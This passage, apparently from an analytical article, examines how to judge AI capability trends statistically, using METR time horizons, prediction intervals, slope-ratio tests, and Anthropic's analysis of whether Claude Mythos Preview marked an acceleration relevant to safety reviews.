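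Reasonable changes to the analysis can also add up. Using only private tasks and applying the SIMEX correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. That range is at the lower end of the interval. This combination is pessimistic, since the model's results on the public tasks seem genuine.

A confidence interval allows for random error in both directions, but most of the changes Barry tried made the newest horizons shorter. More tasks would narrow the interval without correcting a curve of the wrong shape, so an error that fits inside the interval today might fall outside it later.

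In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that models' results are correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The correlation doesn't help with an error that affects only the models near the end of the task collection.

By the slope formula, the same error at the end of the line changes the slope less when it is spread over more time. This supports a commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, who accepts that current measurements are noisy and easy to game but argues that the case for exponential growth also rests on six earlier years of data and on similar trends in other datasets. The next table starts from METR's January figures and the line through the five releases. It assumes that the newest model's true horizon is 36% below the measured one and that the error grew steadily from zero over the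 whole series.

| Series | Length | Measured doubling time | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 81 months | 196 days | 207 days |
| Since 2023 | 32 months | 131 days | 143 days |
| Since 2024 | About 20 months | 89 days | 98 days |
| Five releases of 2025 | 9 months | 118 days | 163 days |

An error of this size hardly affects the long-run rate and explains little of the difference between growth since 2019 and growth since 2024. But it could distort a rate measured over less than a year, and Lee gave this warning about the apparent acceleration of early 2026.

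The true correction might go the other way. Barry's changes mostly suggest that recent growth was slower than it looked, but METR's January 2026 revision, which added longer tasks, had made recent growth look faster.

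## Judging a new release against the trend

An evaluator who has fitted a trend can ask whether a new model is better than the last one, whether it scores what the trend predicts, and whether progress has sped up. In the earlier example, scores rose from 62 to 74.5 over ten releases, and the fitted line gained 1.45 points per release. Suppose an eleventh model scores 76. It leads the tenth by 1.5 points, or 0.35 standard errors, so the two could easily be equally capable. The line predicts 74.6, so the model is on trend. A single score provides almost no evidence about whether progress has sped up.

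The new model, the eleventh, is on trend and barely distinguishable from the one before it, but the developer's safeguards may now be too weak if the developer designed them for the first model. The eleventh model leads the first by 14 points, or 3.3 standard errors.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model 157 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's February model 156. At 14 points a year, the trend predicts a gain of 2.7 points over the ten weeks between the two releases. Since the uncertainty intervals for such models extend 2 or 3 points to either side, the scores are compatible with both no gain and a gain that matches the trend.

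### How far a new model can lie from the line

A prediction interval gives the range in which a new model should fall if the trend continues:

predicted score ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)²/Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of past releases, s is their typical distance from the line, and t₀ is the new model's date. For a 95% interval, k comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.3 for ten releases.

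Without the 1 under the square root, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line, meaning the average score of models released on that date. The 1 accounts for the scatter of individual models around that line. In the example, where s is 2.9 points, the confidence interval for the line at the eleventh release runs from 70.0 to 79.2, and the prediction interval for the model runs from 66.4 to 82.8.

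More releases would narrow the trend line's interval towards zero. The interval for a new release can never get much narrower than 1.96 × s on either side, because individual models would still scatter around a perfectly known trend. An evaluator who mistakenly used the line's interval to judge new releases would flag nearly a quarter of ordinary ones as off trend, instead of 5%.

Calling a release "on trend" can be a weak claim. A model could score up to 8.2 points above the trend line, almost six releases' worth of progress, and still fall within the prediction interval. The interval also widens for later releases, to 10 points on either side of the line by the fifteenth.

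The formula assumes independent scatter around a fixed line. If progress is closer to a random walk, the interval should widen faster. The formula also assumes that the evaluator measured the new model as precisely as the old ones, which is often wrong at the frontier.

### Why a changed slope is harder to establish than a positive one

To show that progress has sped up, an evaluator has to estimate two slopes and subtract one from the other. If the change comes halfway through a series, each half has half as many releases, and its slope has 2.8 times the standard error of a slope fitted to the whole series. Subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the error by a further √2, so the change in slope has four times the standard error of the overall slope.

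Detecting a change in slope as large as the original slope takes about 2.5 times as many releases as detecting the slope itself. For example, when the gain per release is half the noise, 8 releases give a 90% chance of detecting progress. Having the same chance of detecting a doubling of the pace takes about 20 releases, 10 before the change and 10 after.

Evaluators usually want to detect a change in trend early, but noise can delay detection by several releases. Suppose ten releases gained an average of 1.5 points each, with a noise standard deviation of 3 points, and later releases gain an average of 3 points each. The first later release will be only 1.5 points above the old trend line on average, while the standard error of the prediction for that release is 3.6 points. The expected gap doesn't exceed 1.96 standard errors until the seventh release after the change. Testing all the later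 releases together would detect the change somewhat sooner.

Nobody knows the date of a change in a trend in advance. If an analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the sharpest bend, some of that bend will be due to chance. A gradual acceleration can also look like a bend. Moss's four trend shapes fitted METR's data about equally well but imply very different things about whether the pace is rising.

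### Simulated accelerations and the break of 2024

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly the Rosetta Stone method could detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth. The simulated models' capability rises at a constant rate until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then twice as fast, while benchmark difficulty keeps rising at its old rate. In their example settings, 600 models are released over ten years, and each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks.

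The method estimates every model's capability from benchmark scores alone, fits two joined lines to the frontier models, and picks the break date that gives the best fit. It raises an alarm if the slope ratio (the slope after the break divided by the slope before it) exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method flags a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise affects detection time more than the size of the acceleration does. Going from half the baseline noise to four times as much makes detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while an eightfold acceleration is only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one. Detection is 27% faster if every model speeds up than if a quarter of them do.

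However, the method also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data collection period. If the pace doubled in one of every ten periods an evaluator checked, and the method always detected it, 100 checks would produce 10 correct alarms and, at the 38% rate, about 34 false ones. Fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

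The rule compares two estimated slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. A few models that score high by chance after a supposed break are therefore enough to trigger it, which explains both the quick detection and the false alarms. The example settings are also more favorable than real conditions. They provide 60 models a year, with noise worth about one month of progress, whereas only 13 models set a record on the Epoch index in the two years from September 2024. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging accelerations to investigate, not for confirming them. They suggest replacing it with methods from sequential testing, which can limit false alarms when an analyst checks the data repeatedly.

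On real data from 2023 onwards, the method finds a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This ratio is just under the method's threshold of 2, so it would not have been flagged as an acceleration. Adding older models moves the break to the middle of 2024 and lowers the ratio to 1.7.

A ratio near 2 proves little on its own, given the false alarm rate. But METR's task horizons, which come from different tasks, also grew faster from 2024, with a ratio of about 1.75 in the original study. That makes a real acceleration likely, although both analyses cover many of the same models. The exact date is less certain. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models, and Ho and colleagues think those models are probably why a forecast made that September would have been too low.

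### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used slope ratios in its safety decisions since April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners. The method appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the exact numbers.

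Anthropic fits two lines to the Claude models that set a new high on the index at release, placing the break at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The second line is 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the break. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

The highest ratio depends on a single model, Mythos Preview, the only one released after Opus 4.6, and it came only two months later. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's index value is about 3.3 points on either side. Over two months, an error of that size alone changes the slope by about 20 points a year in either direction.

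To check the result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the whole index as of each earlier release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The bend persisted, but its size varied considerably. The choice of benchmarks worries Anthropic most, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Few existing benchmarks are hard enough to measure it precisely.

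Nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points. Dividing these gaps by the slope puts Opus 4.7 about 0.9 months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview 5.1 months. At the earlier estimate of 15.7 points a year, the same 5.8-point gap would put Mythos Preview 4.4 months ahead.

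A prediction interval helps judge these gaps. Suppose the eight models are evenly spaced and lie about 1.2 points from their line, as Epoch's record holders do. The next model should then fall within 3.7 points of the line, so Opus 4.7 is on trend and Mythos Preview is not. Allowing for the extra uncertainty in Mythos Preview's value widens the interval to 4.7 points either side of the line, but Mythos Preview is still outside it.

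But Anthropic's error bars may be too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with new benchmarks. For a simple average of independent scores, the variance would be (1 − 0.8)/0.8, or one quarter, of the correct value, and the error bars would be half the correct width. If Anthropic didn't correct for this, the corrected prediction interval for Mythos Preview extends about 8.6 points on either side, which is wide enough to include a gap of 5.8 points.

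### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic measures the slope because its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of such automation. Anthropic interprets a dramatic speedup as two years of progress in one year.

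A slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 is close to or above that doubling, but Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not caused the acceleration. First, the people behind the main advances said in interviews that AI had not helped them significantly. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic has kept the details secret, sharing more of them only with outside reviewers.

Second, a bend in the trend at Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. If a model doubled the pace of research, the evidence would appear only in later models, so a slope test detects automation late.

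Third, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than working without AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4×. Anthropic argues that overall progress also depends on computing power for experiments, and estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40×. If the pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 1.3 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a fourfold gain would speed it up by about 1.75 times, which is much closer to the threshold.

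Fourth, in the first weeks of internal use, staff reported that the model had made several large research contributions on its own. Anthropic looked into these reports and found that either the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Anthropic is less confident in its conclusion than it was for any earlier model. It relies most on daily experience, which suggests that the model is not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The index prompted the investigation, but the final judgment came mainly from other evidence, as Ho and colleagues recommend.

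Model size may also explain the bend. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was back on the trend line. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as evidence that Mythos Preview is above trend because it is a larger model. If so, the jump reflects a decision to build a bigger model, and a trend line through models of different sizes reflects both such decisions and the underlying pace of progress.

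A model's lead over the trend also depends on which date is used. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The old trend line rises 1.6 points in six weeks, so dating the model by its first internal use would increase its lead by that much, unless Anthropic dated the older models the same way.

### A jump or a faster pace

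Later models show whether a bend was a single jump or the start of faster growth. After a single jump, new models should stay a constant distance above the old trend line, but if growth has sped up for good, that distance should keep increasing.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that Claude Opus 4.8 was exactly on the straight line. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3 (interval 157.3 to 165.4), compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, which Anthropic describes as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5.

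The next table extends the trend line of 13.6 points a year. Each later model's gain over Mythos Preview is added to Mythos Preview's gap of 5.8 points. The last column shows what the gaps would have been if the pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out in February.

| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | Points above the old line | Expected gap with a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | 158.9 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
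| Mythos 5 | June 9 | 161.3 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 162.1 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in nine weeks, almost exactly what the old slope predicts. Anthropic concludes that the trend shifted up once and then continued at its old rate. Anthropic can therefore describe Mythos 5 as above the historical trend line and also as on the established trend, if the latter includes the shift.

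A single jump fits the three gaps better than a doubled pace, but each model's standard error is about 2 points, and perhaps twice that, so a doubled pace is also possible. A line drawn from the old trend in February through Mythos Preview alone rises 3.6 times as fast as the old line. Adding Mythos 5 lowers that ratio to 2.5, and adding Opus 5 lowers it to 2.1. The ratio should keep falling towards 1 if there was a single jump, but settle near 2 if the pace doubled. Three models are too few to tell which happened, and Anthropic also calls the picture inconclusive.

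Opus 5 also weakens the idea that size alone explains the bend. It is the first model in the Opus class to score above the old trend, and it matches Mythos 5. Anthropic classed it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope ratio, even though it had the highest value so far. Anthropic did count Mythos 5 as a new frontier model, although its interval overlapped Mythos Preview's. Including Opus 5 would probably have lowered the ratio, so leaving it out didn't hide an acceleration. But such choices would be easier to trust if a rule set in advance decided which models count.

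Other tests suggest that Mythos 5's gain was modest. In one, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the results, so it repeated the test on fixed hardware. Mythos 5 achieved a 70-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 61-fold one, an improvement of 14%. Compared with the 42-fold speed-up that Anthropic had previously published for Mythos Preview, the improvement would have looked like 64%.

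METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, so the results are also consistent with a larger gain. METR's view relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, so it is only a partly independent check.

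### Choosing the model to compare with

A model can be on trend on a general index and still make a large advance in a dangerous skill. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With safeguards switched off, it built a complete attack in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7. It got at least partway in 68.8% of attempts, up from 35.2%. Mythos Preview, which came out before Opus 4.8, built a complete attack in 70.8% of attempts.

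Decisions about safeguards therefore require comparing models' absolute capability in each area of risk. Anthropic gave Opus 5 protections against cyberattacks similar to those on Fable 5 because Opus 5's skills were, in some cases, close to those of Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, which followed in September, is the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to those of Fable 5.1, covering biology as well as cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes that model as an advance in coding and scientific reasoning.

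Comparisons with earlier models also determine how much new analysis a release gets. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the report, it has to explain how the new model changes the report's analysis. The models in the report remain the baseline until the next report, so small gains across releases add up. But "significantly" leaves room for judgment, and a series of small gains can still fail to clearly trigger the requirement.

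Anthropic's assessments of the risk from misaligned models, which might pursue goals their developers didn't intend, show how such a series can form. It judged that Mythos 5 didn't significantly increase this risk, partly because it was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview. It then judged that Opus 5 didn't increase the risk either, partly because it was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Across the two steps, the index rose by 3.2 points, or nearly three months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic also based its judgments on direct tests of each model's behaviour.

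The choice of earlier model also matters in the EU code, which has exemptions for models comparably safe to an earlier one. If that earlier model can itself have been exempt, more change can build up across releases than if it must have passed a full assessment.

Suppose a model needs a full review when it scores more than 5 index points above its reference, and each release gains 2 points. If the reference is always the previous release, no model needs a review, as with releases A to F. If the reference stays fixed, the third release after it is 6 points ahead and needs a full review. Once that model passes, it becomes the new reference.

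A cumulative limit also catches the third release by adding up the gains since the last review. It is useful when the old model is no longer available or scores near zero on current tests. But if evaluators measure each step separately, the errors accumulate too. Five steps with a standard error of 2 points each give a total with a standard error of 4.5 points, whereas a direct comparison with the reference would have a standard error of 2 points.

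A fixed reference also needs a rule for noise. If a review requires proof that the gain exceeds 5 points, imprecise tests will let some models with larger gains avoid review. The alternative is to require a review unless the evaluator can show that the gain is below 5 points. If the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 4.1 points above the measured gain. A model with the same score as the reference would avoid a review, but one with a measured gain of 2 points would not. This rule would give developers a reason to measure their models more precisely.

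The developer can also use the trend to estimate when the next review will be due. At 13.6 points a year, a model exactly on trend passes a 5-point limit after about 4.4 months, so the developer can schedule the review before that model exists.
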